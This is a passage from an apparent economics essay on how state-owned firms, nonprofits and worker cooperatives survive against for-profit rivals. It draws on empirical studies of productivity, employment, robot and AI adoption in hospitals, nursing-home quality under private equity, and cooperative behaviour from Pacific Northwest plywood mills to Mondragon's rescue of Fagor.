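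Cusolito and colleagues then calculated how each country's productivity would change if every state firm closed and its finance went to private firms in the same sector. The results ranged from a loss of about 40 per cent to a gain of 35 per cent. The largest loss was in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where state firms were three times as productive as private ones on this measure. In Ukraine, private firms were more productive, so the closures would raise productivity. Closing only the worst state firms would raise productivity in every country, by up to 15 per cent.

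These results seem to conflict with the other European study, which also covers Bosnia. There, the typical state-linked firm had less than half the revenue per worker of the typical private firm, and its return on assets was 0.2 per cent against 3.3 per cent. The two studies define state ownership differently and measure different things. Sanchez-Navarro's country figures describe the median firm, while a few large firms can dominate a country's total productivity. Also, because value added includes wages, a state firm with many workers and little finance can add a lot of value per euro invested while earning almost no profit and having low revenue per worker.

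The 40 per cent loss is a model's estimate, which no country has tested. The model leaves out any good reason for a subsidy and treats the ordinary costs of moving finance between firms as distortions. A monopoly that charges high prices may also look technically efficient. Even so, the calculation is a useful warning against assuming that every state-owned firm has high costs. In some industries the state firm may be the best producer in the country and would need no protection.

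### Why some governments run their firms better

Some evidence about where the gap comes from is available from China, where the government set up a commission in 2003 to supervise state firms more closely. Li and Zhang (2022), in *Does External Monitoring from the Government Improve the Performance of State-Owned Enterprises?*, compared firms before and after the change and between places where supervision was easier or harder. They estimated the prices firms paid for inputs separately from productivity, so they could distinguish overpayment from inefficient production.

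Chinese state firms were 20 per cent less productive than private ones, according to the summary of Li and Zhang's work in *Can a Tiger Change Its Stripes?* (Harrison, Meyer and colleagues, 2019). The new supervision halved the gap and lowered the prices that state firms paid for inputs. Li and Zhang attribute the improvement to less self-dealing by managers in procurement and less shirking in managing production.

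Money lost to inflated purchases neither protects jobs at the firm nor improves its service to the public. A government can close this part of the efficiency gap without giving up the firm or hurting its workers.

Politics matters as well as supervision. Esade's *The impact of political ideology on state-owned enterprises performance* summarises a meta-analysis by Ruth Aguilera and colleagues, who pooled 193 studies covering 131 countries and 53 years. State ownership generally went with weaker financial performance, but less so under right-leaning governments, which are more willing to put profit ahead of social aims. The difference between governments was larger after the 2008 financial crisis.

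Pooling so many studies makes it unlikely that the gap is peculiar to one country, but governments may still own weaker firms to begin with. If the influence of ideology is real, an election can harden a state firm's budget constraint without any sale, because the new minister only has to ask for a higher return.

### Do state firms keep more workers?

If prices and purchases were the same, 32 per cent lower revenue per worker would mean 47 per cent more workers for the same sales. This probably overstates the extra staff, since some state firms charge less than their rivals. But other evidence also suggests that state firms keep more workers. Sanchez-Navarro cites work by Dewenter and Malatesta which found that, among the world's largest companies, state-owned ones used more labour and earned less. Li and Liang found surplus workers in Chinese firms.

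The extra workers could account for much of the missing profit. If wages take 20 per cent of sales at a private firm, a state firm with the same sales and 47 per cent more workers on the same pay would spend about 29 per cent. That difference of 9 percentage points is larger than the measured gap in margins, which is about 6 points.

State-linked firms also increased their workforces by about 2.9 percentage points more per year than private firms of the same size, age and industry. Much of this difference disappears without the adjustment for size, because state-linked firms were larger and larger firms generally grew more slowly. The state sector's share of jobs in the sample nevertheless fell from 16.7 per cent in 2011 to 14.3 per cent in 2020.

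Sanchez-Navarro concludes that state-linked firms preserved employment better than private ones when sales collapsed during the pandemic in 2020, but the estimates only partly support this. Job growth remained faster in state-linked firms than in similar private firms, as it had been before the pandemic. This lead did not widen significantly for state-linked firms as a group or for those the state owned outright. It widened by 1.5 points where the state held between 25 and 50 per cent, and by 0.9 points where it held a larger share short of full ownership, though the evidence for the second increase is weak. If governments had been using their firms to protect workers from the crisis, one would expect the clearest effect where they had full control.

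A single year is also weak evidence about lasting changes in technology. An owner may keep idle staff through a slump because customers will return and hiring and training new people would be costly. When a machine has taken over the work, the owner has no reason to expect that the staff will be needed for it again.

The private rivals in these data also employed people. State owners tolerated payrolls larger than those rivals' by perhaps 9% of sales. Against a rival with hardly any staff, the difference would approach the state firm's entire payroll, 29% of sales, less the cost of the rival's machines.

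### Robots in Chinese cities

One study, *Is an Army of Robots Marching on Chinese Jobs?* (Giuntella and Wang, 2019), appeared to test directly whether state employers protect jobs from automation. It reported that robots had reduced employment in Chinese cities and that the losses were concentrated in the state sector.

They had no count of robots in each city, so they estimated how exposed each one was:

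exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of the city's jobs in 2000 × robots per thousand workers in that industry nationally)

A city with many car factories has high exposure under this formula, because carmakers bought the most robots. Local booms could affect both robot purchases and jobs, which would make the effect of robots hard to isolate. To reduce this problem, Giuntella and Wang predicted exposure in China from the spread of robots through the same industries in nine European countries. They then compared changes in 261 cities between 2000 and 2016.

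Robots had no significant effect on the share of a city's population in work or on private employment. State-sector employment fell by about 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of additional exposure to robots. This result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, although it became more precise when Giuntella and Wang left out Shenzhen and Dongguan, the two cities where exposure rose most. Average wages fell by 7.7 per cent, but the wage data covered only the state sector, so they cannot show whether private workers did better.

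The "state-owned" category is also broader than its name suggests. It includes public institutions that do no business and foreign firms, whose share of the category's jobs rose from 5.5 per cent in 2000 to perhaps 15 per cent in 2016. If a foreign-owned factory replaced its assembly workers with robots, those jobs would have counted as "state" job losses. Foxconn, the Taiwanese maker of iPhones, replaced more than 400,000 jobs in China with robots between 2012 and 2016.

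The Chinese state sector was also shrinking fast over the same period for reasons unrelated to robots. Harrison and colleagues report that by 2013 closures and sales had reduced the number of state-owned industrial firms to 22 per cent of the 1998 figure. When the government sells a factory, its jobs are counted as private even if every worker stays. If such sales were more common in industries that later bought many robots, the method would wrongly attribute the loss of state jobs to robots. Giuntella and Wang checked whether employment had already been falling in the more exposed cities before the robots came and found no sign of it, which makes this error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

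The finding does not appear in the published paper. The abstract and introduction of a later version, Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2022), *How do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?*, do not mention it. The main text of the final article, Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024), *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, breaks the results down by education, age and sex but not by type of employer. It replaces the city employment figures with a survey that followed 7,098 workers from 2010 to 2016. A rise of one standard deviation in exposure to robots lowered a worker's chance of having a job by 5.4 percentage points and hourly earnings by about 8 per cent. Those who kept their jobs worked about 8 per cent longer. The job losses were largest among people with little schooling, and exposure had no significant effect on the employment of those with at least three years of college.

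The published article is good evidence that robots displaced Chinese workers, but it does not show whether state employers displaced more or fewer of them than private employers did. The 2019 result is too fragile to show that state firms automate faster, but it is a reason not to assume that they automate more slowly.

### A state owner can order machines too

State ownership might speed up automation, because politicians can value modern industry as well as the jobs emphasised in the political account of soft budgets. In 2014 China's president, Xi Jinping, called for a robot revolution in manufacturing. The five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 set aside billions of yuan to help manufacturers buy robots and other advanced machinery, and Guangdong province promised 150 billion dollars for robots and automation centres. Giuntella and colleagues also cite research showing that innovation subsidies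 in China go preferentially to state-owned and politically connected firms.

A government's wishes can push a state-owned firm towards keeping a worker or towards replacing them with a machine. Suppose the worker costs 10 a year and a machine that does the same job costs 8. The government may also count a benefit from keeping the job, such as votes or social peace, or from automating it, such as prestige or progress towards a national target.

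| Owner | Worker's cost after any political benefit | Machine's cost after any political benefit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private owner | 10 | 8 | Machine |
| Government that values the job at 3 | 7 | 8 | Worker |
| Government that values the job at 3 and automation at 4 | 7 | 4 | Machine |

A government that values both jobs and modernisation may automate work that private firms still leave to people. If the machine cost 11 and the worker 10, a private owner would keep the worker. The government in the last row would count both as costing 7, so a slightly stronger wish to modernise would lead it to choose the machine. If the machine's price fell below 7, even a government that valued only the job would choose the machine.

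The form of support also matters. Firms buy machinery with capital and pay workers out of revenue, so cheap capital lowers the cost of machines but not of workers. Soft loans may therefore encourage a sheltered firm to automate, while a subsidy tied to the payroll would do the opposite. Chinese state firms fit the first case fairly well. Cusolito and colleagues cite a study by Jurzyk and Ruane of listed Chinese companies from 2002 to 2019, in which the state firms paid lower interest rates and were 30 per cent less productive, largely because they got less out of their capital. State firms evidently had too many machines as well as too many workers.

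In their 2019 paper, Giuntella and Wang also found more strikes and protests in provinces with greater exposure to robots, especially over layoffs and pay. A government that worries about unrest therefore has a reason to slow automation, and it can order state-owned firms to do so. But the same officials may also have production targets to meet, and which concern prevails could differ between provinces.

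Evidence on robot adoption is only a partial guide to AI adoption. The Chinese studies use data that end in 2016 and count machines for tasks such as welding, painting, assembly and packing. Software that plans deliveries or answers customers needs less capital than a robotic production line, so its adoption should depend less on cheap loans and more on the government's instructions.

Such instructions could also cover who makes the decisions. According to Esade, Norway's government introduced gender quotas on the boards of its state firms three years before imposing them on private companies. A government could require its firms to keep people in charge of investment, safety or dismissals while private rivals handed these decisions over to AI. If that cost 3 or 4% of sales, as in the earlier example, it would be less than the profit that state owners already forgo on average. But it would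 add to the existing gap unless the government first recovered some of the money now lost to inflated purchases and poor management. A later government that wanted higher returns could just as easily withdraw the instruction.

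## How do nonprofits survive against for-profit rivals?

A new minister can ask a state-owned firm for a higher return, but nobody is in a position to ask this of a nonprofit, because under the nondistribution constraint a nonprofit may not pay its surplus to the people who control it. The money has to stay in the organisation, where managers can save it or spend it on buildings, services and salaries. Within limits, they can also spend it on themselves. *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) mentions shorter working days, longer holidays, free meals and better offices.

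For-profit firms make nearly all cars, nonprofits dominate child care in the United States, and both run hospitals. A good explanation of how nonprofits survive should also account for this pattern.

### Why buyers might trust a nonprofit

In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann attributed the survival of nonprofits to "contract failure", which occurs when buyers cannot check that they are getting what they pay for. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* still describes this as the leading economic theory. A woman who pays for her father's nursing home cannot watch the night shift, and a donor to famine relief cannot see whether the food arrives. A for-profit seller could skimp and keep the savings, but a nonprofit's managers cannot keep them, so they have less reason to skimp. Buyers may therefore prefer a nonprofit even if it charges more. Glaeser and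 Shleifer cite research by Burton Weisbrod which found that for-profit nursing homes used more sedatives, a cheap way to keep patients calm.

Glaeser and Shleifer turned this argument into a model that works even if the founder is entirely selfish. The founder chooses a legal form, sells the service, and only then decides how good to make it. No court can verify the quality. Skimping saves money but harms the founder in non-monetary ways, such as a worse reputation or a bad conscience. In a nonprofit, the founder can take the surplus only as perquisites, and a perquisite that costs 1 is worth d to the founder, where d is less than 1.

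If c(q) is the cost of providing quality q, and b is the non-cash cost of lowering quality by one unit, a for-profit founder chooses the quality at which

c′(q) = b

and a nonprofit founder chooses the quality at which

d × c′(q) = b

Each further improvement costs more than the last, so the nonprofit founder settles on a higher quality. Buyers expect this and pay more.

Suppose a nursing home can save 10 per resident by hiring less competent staff. The founder would lose the equivalent of 9 per resident through a damaged reputation and a guilty conscience. The founder also values perks at 80 per cent of what they cost.

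| | For-profit | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| What the saving is worth to the founder | 10 | 8 |
| Non-cash cost of skimping | 9 | 9 |
| Decision | Skimp | Keep the good staff |
| Price families will pay | 100 | 115 |
| Cost of care | 80 | 90 |
| Surplus | 20 | 25 |
| Founder's gain | 20 − 9 = 11 | 25 × 0.8 = 20 |

The founder does better by giving up the right to the profits, unless the business is very profitable. If both costs of care fell by 60 and prices stayed the same, the founder would gain 71 from the for-profit home and 68 from the nonprofit. A technology that lowered costs much faster than prices could therefore lead new founders away from nonprofits, although competition would usually lower prices too.

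*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) disputes the idea that nonprofits are generally more trustworthy. It argues that comparing the two managers' gains from cheating with each other is a mistake, as the example above shows. The nonprofit founder keeps the good staff because skimping would cost 9 and bring only 8. If fewer people were watching the nonprofit and skimping cost its founder only 7, the founder would skimp too. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* raises a different objection, that contract failure helps explain nonprofits that serve donors but confuses the analysis of those that serve customers.

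### What covers a nonprofit's costs

In the survival condition, revenue − cost + support ≥ required return, trust raises revenue. Nonprofits have several other sources of shelter.

Nonprofits have no shareholders, so they can operate without making a profit after paying interest to their lenders. As with the patient owner, this lets them survive with higher costs than for-profit rivals, and the cost gap it can cover is larger when the organisation uses more capital. It should therefore matter more to a hospital than to an advice centre.

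Tax exemptions lower costs, though an exemption from profit tax is worth nothing to an organisation that makes no surplus. Glaeser and Shleifer doubt that taxes explain why nonprofits exist. John Muir founded the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, in 1892, long before the modern federal income tax. In 1994, 55 per cent of American donors lived in households with incomes below $40,000, and most donors gained little from the tax deduction. This is good evidence about why nonprofits were founded but weaker evidence about how they compete today, because a hospital that pays no property tax has a cost advantage over a rival that does, regardless of why it was founded.

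Gifts are a form of support, and Glaeser and Shleifer expect unrestricted ones to go to nonprofits even without a tax advantage, because a gift to a for-profit firm simply makes its owner richer. A nonprofit's founder soon has enough perquisites and becomes less interested in skimping to pay for more.

Volunteers lower costs and, according to Glaeser and Shleifer, provide nearly 40 per cent of the labour in American nonprofits. A food bank that relies on volunteers has hardly any wage bill, so a rival that automates the work with cheap machines would struggle to undercut it on labour costs.

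Older nonprofits can also use past savings to cover losses. American nonprofit hospitals held nearly $300 billion in investments in 2023, according to *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals* (Friebel, Arnold and colleagues, 2026). A hospital with a large endowment is in effect its own supporting organisation. But savings offer little protection against a large cost gap. In the earlier example, the business that kept its old methods had sales of 70 and a shortfall of 27 a year. To cover that shortfall from investments yielding 5 per cent, it would need an endowment of 540, nearly eight times its annual sales.

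### Slow to grow and slow to leave

Unlike a for-profit chain, a nonprofit hospital cannot sell shares to build in a growing suburb, because a share is a claim on profits that a nonprofit is not allowed to distribute. It has to borrow, save or ask for gifts. *Ownership Form and Trapped Capital in the Hospital Industry* (Hansmann, Kessler and McClellan, 2003) cites two older studies which found that for-profit hospitals had a larger market share where the population had recently grown fast.

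Nonprofits are also slow to shrink. A nonprofit hospital, for example, has no shareholders to press its managers to close a half-empty ward, and outsiders can't buy it in a hostile takeover. Its managers can reinvest every surplus and draw on savings in bad years, and they may sincerely believe that their duty is to provide as much hospital care as possible. Doctors whose income depends on the hospital will usually agree. Hansmann and colleagues call nonprofits "capital traps" because they can keep their buildings and equipment for decades, even if they get no special subsidy and their for-profit rivals are much more efficient.

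American hospitals were a good place to test this because, between 1980 and 1999, the total days patients spent in short-stay hospitals fell by 45 per cent, while the number of beds fell by only 25 per cent. Hansmann and colleagues measured changes in demand by changes in the elderly population of 12,753 urban postal districts between 1985 and 1994. They compared districts within the same metropolitan area to see how much each kind of hospital cut its beds where the elderly population fell.

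| Type of hospital | Cut in beds for each 1% fall in the elderly population | Total fall in beds, 1985 to 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| For-profit | 0.146% | 21.4% |
| Public | 0.110% | 29.6% |
| Religious nonprofit | 0.109% | 32.5% |
| Secular nonprofit | 0.043% | 20.0% |

Secular nonprofit hospitals responded less than a third as strongly as for-profit hospitals. Religious hospitals responded about as much as public ones, perhaps because a church acts somewhat like an owner and has other uses for its money.

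The totals in the last column show that secular nonprofits lost almost as large a share of their beds as for-profit hospitals did. Hansmann and colleagues point out that nonprofits were concentrated in areas with more spare beds, so they had more to cut. Still, secular nonprofits lost a fifth of their beds in nine years, so the absence of owners slowed the contraction but didn't stop it. Where the elderly population rose, secular nonprofits did not grow noticeably more slowly than for-profit hospitals. Hansmann and colleagues suggest that nonprofit managers' wish to expand made up for their difficulty in raising capital.

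State ownership of hospitals proved less durable than nonprofit ownership. Between 1971 and 1992, the public share of American hospital beds fell from 31 to 24 per cent and the for-profit share doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, while the nonprofit share rose slightly from 63 to 64 per cent. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance schemes for old and poor people, had begun to pay for much of the care that public hospitals used to provide free, and governments wanted to spend the money on other things. Duggan, Gupta and colleagues (2023) estimate in *The Impact of Privatization* that public control of hospitals declined by 42 per cent between 1983 and 2019.

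Hansmann and colleagues think that nonprofits often matter most in the early years of a service, before insurers or governments pay for it and before it is standard enough for for-profit firms to provide it well. After that, nonprofits may have no particular advantage, but they keep much of the market because their capital is trapped. The main historical example Hansmann and colleagues give is American savings banks. Trapped capital doesn't guarantee jobs, however, because a hospital can keep all its beds and employ fewer people to look after each patient.

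### Do nonprofit hospitals behave differently?

A sceptic could argue that a nonprofit competing for patients has to behave like a for-profit firm. The best-known evidence is Mark Duggan's *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000). From 1990, California paid hospitals extra if they treated a large share of poor patients. Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals responded equally strongly, and both drew profitable publicly insured patients away from public hospitals. Public hospitals had little reason to compete for the money, because local governments cut their own contributions when the hospitals received it. Duggan concluded that the important difference was between public and private hospitals, and that the public hospitals' soft budget constraint caused it. The nonprofits saved the extra money instead of spending it on care, and Duggan found no improvement in the health of the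 poor.

Horwitz (2003), in *Why We Need the Independent Sector*, used eleven years of data on every urban general hospital in the United States and found that the services hospitals offered differed greatly by ownership. Nonprofits systematically provided some services in the public interest that other hospitals did not. Horwitz makes no causal claim.

Both findings can be true, since a nonprofit may pursue a new payment as eagerly as its rivals and still keep open a ward that loses money. Duggan's study is the stronger evidence about how hospitals respond to incentives, because the change in payments came from outside the hospitals, but it covers only one programme in one state.

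Nonprofits may also differ in who benefits from their surpluses. In *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, Glaeser (2002) argues that weak governance often lets nonprofits evolve into something like workers' cooperatives. He found significant signs that elite workers had captured hospitals, museums, universities and churches. If he is right, a nonprofit is more likely to protect its surgeons and professors than its cleaners. He also found that all four types of institution still performed their basic missions reasonably well, probably because they had to compete.

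### Nursing homes and the profit motive

About 70 per cent of American nursing homes are for-profit, compared with fewer than a third of hospitals, according to Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*. If trust decided which organisations survive, we would expect nonprofits to dominate nursing homes, because residents are often too frail or confused to complain.

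The way Americans pay for nursing homes may explain this. The average home gets 75 per cent of its revenue from the government. Patients tend to go to the nearest home, and they respond weakly, if at all, to published quality ratings, according to research cited by Gupta and colleagues. A careful home therefore earns little extra. In the example above, the nonprofit could afford better staff because families paid 115 instead of 100. If the government pays both homes 100, the nonprofit founder gains only 8, less than the for-profit founder's 11.

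Nonprofits seem to provide better care. Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) reports that many earlier studies found lower quality in for-profit homes and in chains. Such comparisons may mislead if different homes attract different patients. Gupta and colleagues dealt with this problem more carefully, though they compared for-profit homes with one another. They studied private equity firms, which buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and have unusually strong incentives to raise profits quickly. Such firms owned under 1 per cent of American skilled nursing facilities in 2005 and 9 per cent in 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021).

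The study covered 4.2 million short-stay patients and about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of these homes. When Gupta and colleagues compared homes before and after the purchase, deaths during a stay or in the following 90 days rose by only about 2 per cent. But the new owners had begun to take healthier patients, which would hide any harm. To correct for this, they used the distance from each patient's house to the nearest homes. Patients who live near a home owned by private equity are more likely to go there, for reasons that have little to do with their health. By this method, going to such a home raised the risk of death by 11 per cent.

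Nursing assistants, who provide most daily care, worked 3 per cent fewer hours per patient after a purchase, while the number of registered nurses rose for the sickest patients. Interest payments more than tripled. Some patients did slightly better under the new owners. Another study that Gupta and colleagues cite found that private equity increased nurse availability in competitive markets and reduced it in concentrated ones. The results broadly support Glaeser and Shleifer's view that a stronger profit motive leads owners to cut costs where buyers cannot easily see it, but they do not measure how much better a nonprofit would have done.

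### Do nonprofits adopt AI more slowly?

American nonprofit hospitals are ahead of for-profit ones in using AI, the opposite of what we would expect if a weaker profit motive slowed automation. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports that 41.1 per cent of nonprofit hospitals were early adopters of generative AI in 2024, compared with 16.9 per cent of government hospitals and 6.5 per cent of for-profit ones. By 2025, 81 per cent of all hospitals used some form of AI, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which surveyed 2,203 hospitals about 16 possible uses. For-profit status was associated with 4.34 fewer uses, even after adjusting for size, profit margin, membership of a hospital system and the supplier of the patient-record software.

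Friebel and colleagues used a stricter test, counting only hospitals that had fully integrated AI into some part of their work in 2024. After adjustment for hospital and market characteristics, the share was 32.4 per cent among nonprofit and government hospitals combined, 33.3 per cent among those owned by private equity and 8.8 per cent among other for-profit hospitals. Only a quarter of the last group responded, so its figure is uncertain. Friebel and colleagues suggest that access to capital may explain the pattern, since a hospital often has to spend $2.5 million to $5 million on AI and wait 18 to 24 months for a positive return. An organisation with large savings and no impatient shareholders can easily wait that long, so the features that shelter nonprofits may also help them invest in AI.

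The most common use of AI in Richwine and colleagues' survey, at 73 per cent of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical notes, which saves doctors time without taking over their jobs. Clerical workers have more reason to worry, since 53 per cent of hospitals used AI to simplify or automate billing and 45 per cent used it to suggest billing codes. *AI Adoption and Hospital Performance* (Aydin, Agac and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 2,979 hospitals in 2022, those using more AI tended to have higher payrolls and more admissions. This does not mean that AI created jobs, because busy hospitals probably hire more people and buy more software. The data also predate most generative AI.

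These studies do not support the idea that the nonprofit form slows the adoption of AI in hospitals, but they did not compare what happened to jobs afterwards under each form of ownership. Under the nondistribution constraint, managers cannot pay out the money they save by automating a job, but they can choose to spend it on another nurse, a new building or higher salaries for doctors. Glaeser's account of elite capture suggests that billing clerks would have less influence over that choice than surgeons. Universities and charities have different funders and do different work, so they may not follow the same pattern as hospitals.

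Hansmann's argument suggests one way nonprofits could keep people in work. Some families will want a person rather than a program to notice when their father is in pain. A nursing home can promise this and then cut the night staff, and the family would find it hard to check. A nonprofit's promise of human attention should therefore be more credible than a for-profit firm's. But somebody still has to pay for that attention, and in American nursing homes it would mostly have to be the government.

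## Do worker-owned firms last, and do they automate less?

When a nonprofit automates a job, its managers decide what to do with the money saved. In a worker cooperative, the workers decide, because they own the firm, usually with one vote each. They choose the board and share the income left after the other bills. Pencavel (2018), in *Worker Cooperatives*, describes this as labour hiring capital, whereas in an ordinary company capital hires labour.

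### A firm that shrinks when prices rise

In 1958 the economist Benjamin Ward asked how a firm would behave if it tried to maximise income per member instead of total profit. His model, which Jaroslav Vanek later developed, has the strange implication that such a firm may want fewer workers and less output when the price of its product goes up.

Suppose a bakery with L workers bakes 100 × √L trays of bread a week, so each extra worker adds a little less than the one before. Rent and ovens cost 1,000 a week. If the workers own the bakery,

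income per member = (price × trays − 1,000) ÷ L

At a price of 4 a tray, income per member is highest with 25 members, who get 40 each. An ordinary bakery that pays a wage of 40 would also employ 25 people and just break even. Then the price rises to 5.

| | Either bakery, price 4 | Cooperative keeps 25 members, price 5 | Cooperative shrinks to 16, price 5 | Ordinary bakery, price 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
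| Workers | 25 | 25 | 16 | 39 |
| Trays | 500 | 500 | 400 | 624 |
| Revenue | 2,000 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 3,122 |
| Pay per worker | 40 | 60 | 62.50 | 40 |
| Owner's profit | 0 | – | – | 562 |

At the new price, the twenty-fifth worker adds about 50 to revenue. An ordinary owner who pays that worker 40 wants to hire more. In the cooperative, the same worker takes home 60, so the other members would be slightly richer without them.

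Burdín (2013), in *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?*, points out that the prediction need not hold if the firm makes several products or can vary inputs other than labour. Members also have little reason to vote for removing nine of the 25 bakers, for a gain of 2.50 a week to the rest, if they do not know which nine will go.

### Pay moves instead of jobs

The best-known test comes from the plywood mills of the US Pacific Northwest, where cooperatives made between a fifth and a quarter of the region's plywood in the 1950s and paid all members the same hourly wage. They operated alongside conventional mills that bought similar logs and sold the same product, and no mill was big enough to influence the price of either.

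Craig and Pencavel (1992), in *The Behavior of Worker Cooperatives*, collected 200 observations on 41 mills in Washington State, covering every second year from 1968 to 1986. They estimated how each kind of mill responded to a change in the price of plywood.

| Response to a 10% rise in the plywood price | 11 cooperatives | 21 unionised mills |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | 9.4% higher | 1.9% higher |
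| Jobs | 0.3% higher | 7.0% higher |
| Output | 9.1% higher | 18.2% higher |

Almost the whole change in price passed through to cooperative members' pay, in bad years as well as good ones. Their output rose with the price, but only half as much as in the unionised mills. The output result is less secure than the others. When Pencavel repeated the exercise with a somewhat different set of mills, the results for pay and jobs held, but the response of cooperative output was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither set of results showed the fall in output that Ward's model allows.

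A dozen plywood mills could be a special case, but *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms* (Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi, 2006) found the same pattern in Italy, though much weaker. It compared about 2,000 cooperatives with more than 150,000 conventional workplaces between 1982 and 1994. When a firm's sales were temporarily 10 per cent above trend, employment rose by almost 4 per cent in conventional firms and 2.5 per cent in cooperatives. Pay rose by 0.3 to 0.5 per cent in conventional firms and 1 per cent in cooperatives. Italian cooperatives did adjust their workforces, but somewhat less than conventional firms.

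Pencavel and colleagues followed workers who moved between the two kinds of firm and estimated that cooperatives also paid 14 per cent less. Some people may accept lower pay in return for a safer job or a say in running the firm. Cooperatives were also exempt at the time from the minimum rates in industry-wide union contracts, though a number of them followed those rates anyway.

Members can also shelter their firm by accepting lower pay. In labour-intensive businesses, this can cover a larger cost gap than forgone profit, which covered only 2 per 100 of sales in the earlier example. If wages take 70 of every 100 in sales, paying 14 per cent less covers almost another 10.

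In *Buying Out the Means of Production* (2025), Elia Benveniste, an economist at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, compared Italian firms that their employees had bought out, usually because the firm was in trouble, with similar firms that restructured under conventional owners. Weekly wages fell by 9.3 per cent after a buyout. When potential dividends were included, total pay fell by about 5 per cent, which could have been due to chance.

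Employment in firms bought out by their workers fell by about 35 per cent at first, but the gap closed within three years. Benveniste attributes the drop mainly to people choosing to leave, since joining a buyout meant putting their unemployment benefits into a risky venture. People who worked in a bought-out firm after the change were 12.8 percentage points more likely than workers in the comparison firms to have a job at any firm within two years. However, they had chosen to stay or join, so they may have differed from the other workers to begin with.

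### Long-lived but rare

Evidence from Uruguay suggests that selection by profit does not remove cooperatives, although one would expect it to if they were inefficient. Burdín used social security records to follow 29,125 firms founded between 1997 and 2009, of which 223 were worker-managed. By the end of the study, 53 per cent of the conventional firms had closed, compared with 40 per cent of the worker-managed ones.

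Much of that difference could come from size. Uruguayan law requires a cooperative to have at least six members, while most conventional firms start smaller, and small firms often fail. Cooperatives are also exempt from the employer's payroll tax on their members' wages. After excluding firms with fewer than six workers and adjusting for tax, Burdín found that a worker-managed firm's risk of closing at any given time was still 29 per cent lower than a conventional firm's. The advantage came from services, with no significant difference in manufacturing or transport. Founders of cooperatives may also be unusually committed to keeping them open, which cannot be measured from the records.

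Cooperatives do not seem to be poor producers either. Craig and Pencavel (1995) compared the plywood mills, and by Pencavel's account the cooperatives produced about 13.5 per cent more than unionised mills from the same labour, logs and machinery. The cooperatives needed one or two supervisors per shift, compared with six or seven in conventional mills, because members monitored each other. One cooperative quadrupled its number of supervisors when it became a conventional company. Benveniste found no significant effect of a buyout on value added per worker.

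Yet worker-owned firms are scarce. Italy has one of the largest cooperative sectors, which Benveniste puts at about 3 per cent of private-sector workers in 2021. The United States has 364 worker cooperatives with fewer than 7,000 workers in total. If cooperatives do not fail more often than other firms, they must be scarce mostly because few people start them and many later convert into other kinds of firm.

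Lack of capital is the usual explanation. Workers have modest savings, and banks worry that members will pay themselves before they repay a loan. In many cooperatives, members also lose their claim on future profits when they leave. Suppose a machine costs 100 and brings in 20 a year for ten years. A member who will retire in four years sees only 80 come back, so they vote against it. The explanation fits Burdín's finding that the survival advantage is in services, which need less equipment, but it fits the Italian evidence less well. Pencavel and colleagues found that cooperatives were more likely than conventional firms to have either very little or a great deal of capital per worker. Benveniste found no significant effect of buyouts on investment.

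Investors can reduce their risk by spreading savings across many firms, but a cooperative's members depend on one firm for both their savings and their wages. This risk probably deters people from joining cooperatives more than it harms existing ones.

Members may also disagree. Hansmann argues that worker ownership succeeds where everyone does much the same work, as in the plywood mills, because a vote among engineers, drivers and cleaners is slow and bitter. The economist Michael Kremer worries that a majority of ordinary earners will vote to level pay and the most skilled will leave. Benveniste's results partly support this. After a buyout, total pay near the top of the firm fell by 10.7 per cent and pay in the middle by 2.2 per cent, and the people who left had earned more than those who left the comparison firms.

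Success can be as dangerous to a cooperative as failure, because its members have a reason to stop admitting new ones. In the bakery with 25 members and a price of 5, each member gets 60. If one retires and the rest hire a replacement at the going wage of 40, they have an extra 20 to share. After enough retirements, a few owners employ everyone else. But this is not inevitable. In a survey of 49 Italian cooperatives in the 1980s, 85 per cent of workers were members, and Uruguay withholds tax advantages from cooperatives whose permanent employees exceed 20 per cent of their members. (Members can also simply sell the firm, unless an asset lock stops them.)

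No single explanation accounts for how rare worker-owned firms are. Capital and risk seem to matter most at the start, when somebody has to put up the money and a founder with a promising idea can usually do better by keeping ownership.

### What Mondragon could and could not do for Fagor

A group of cooperatives can reduce these problems by sharing capital and risk. The best-known example is Mondragon, in the Basque Country of Spain, which dates from 1956 and had an average workforce of 71,415 in 2025. Its cooperatives act as supporting organisations for one another. According to Mondragon's *Annual Report 2025*, each cooperative puts at least 13 per cent of its profit into a common fund for its division, which partly offsets the losses of weaker members. A cooperative can also send surplus workers to another that needs them.

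Fagor Electrodomésticos, which made household appliances, was the group's first cooperative and its largest industrial one. In 2005 it borrowed heavily to buy Brandt, a French rival. Spain's housing market then collapsed, fewer people fitted new kitchens, and cheaper Asian appliances arrived. Fagor's sales fell by a third between 2007 and 2012.

*Inter-Cooperation Mechanisms in Mondragon* (Arando and Arenaza Bengoa, 2018) describes how the other cooperatives tried to save Fagor. Mondragon's central funds provided 300 million euros in capital, loans and guarantees. Fagor's closest sister cooperatives gave 31 million through profit pooling and employment aid, and their members took pay cuts of around 10 per cent. One executive estimated the cost to each of these members at 15,000 to 26,000 euros. In May 2013 the group approved an emergency fund to back a further 70 million euro loan.

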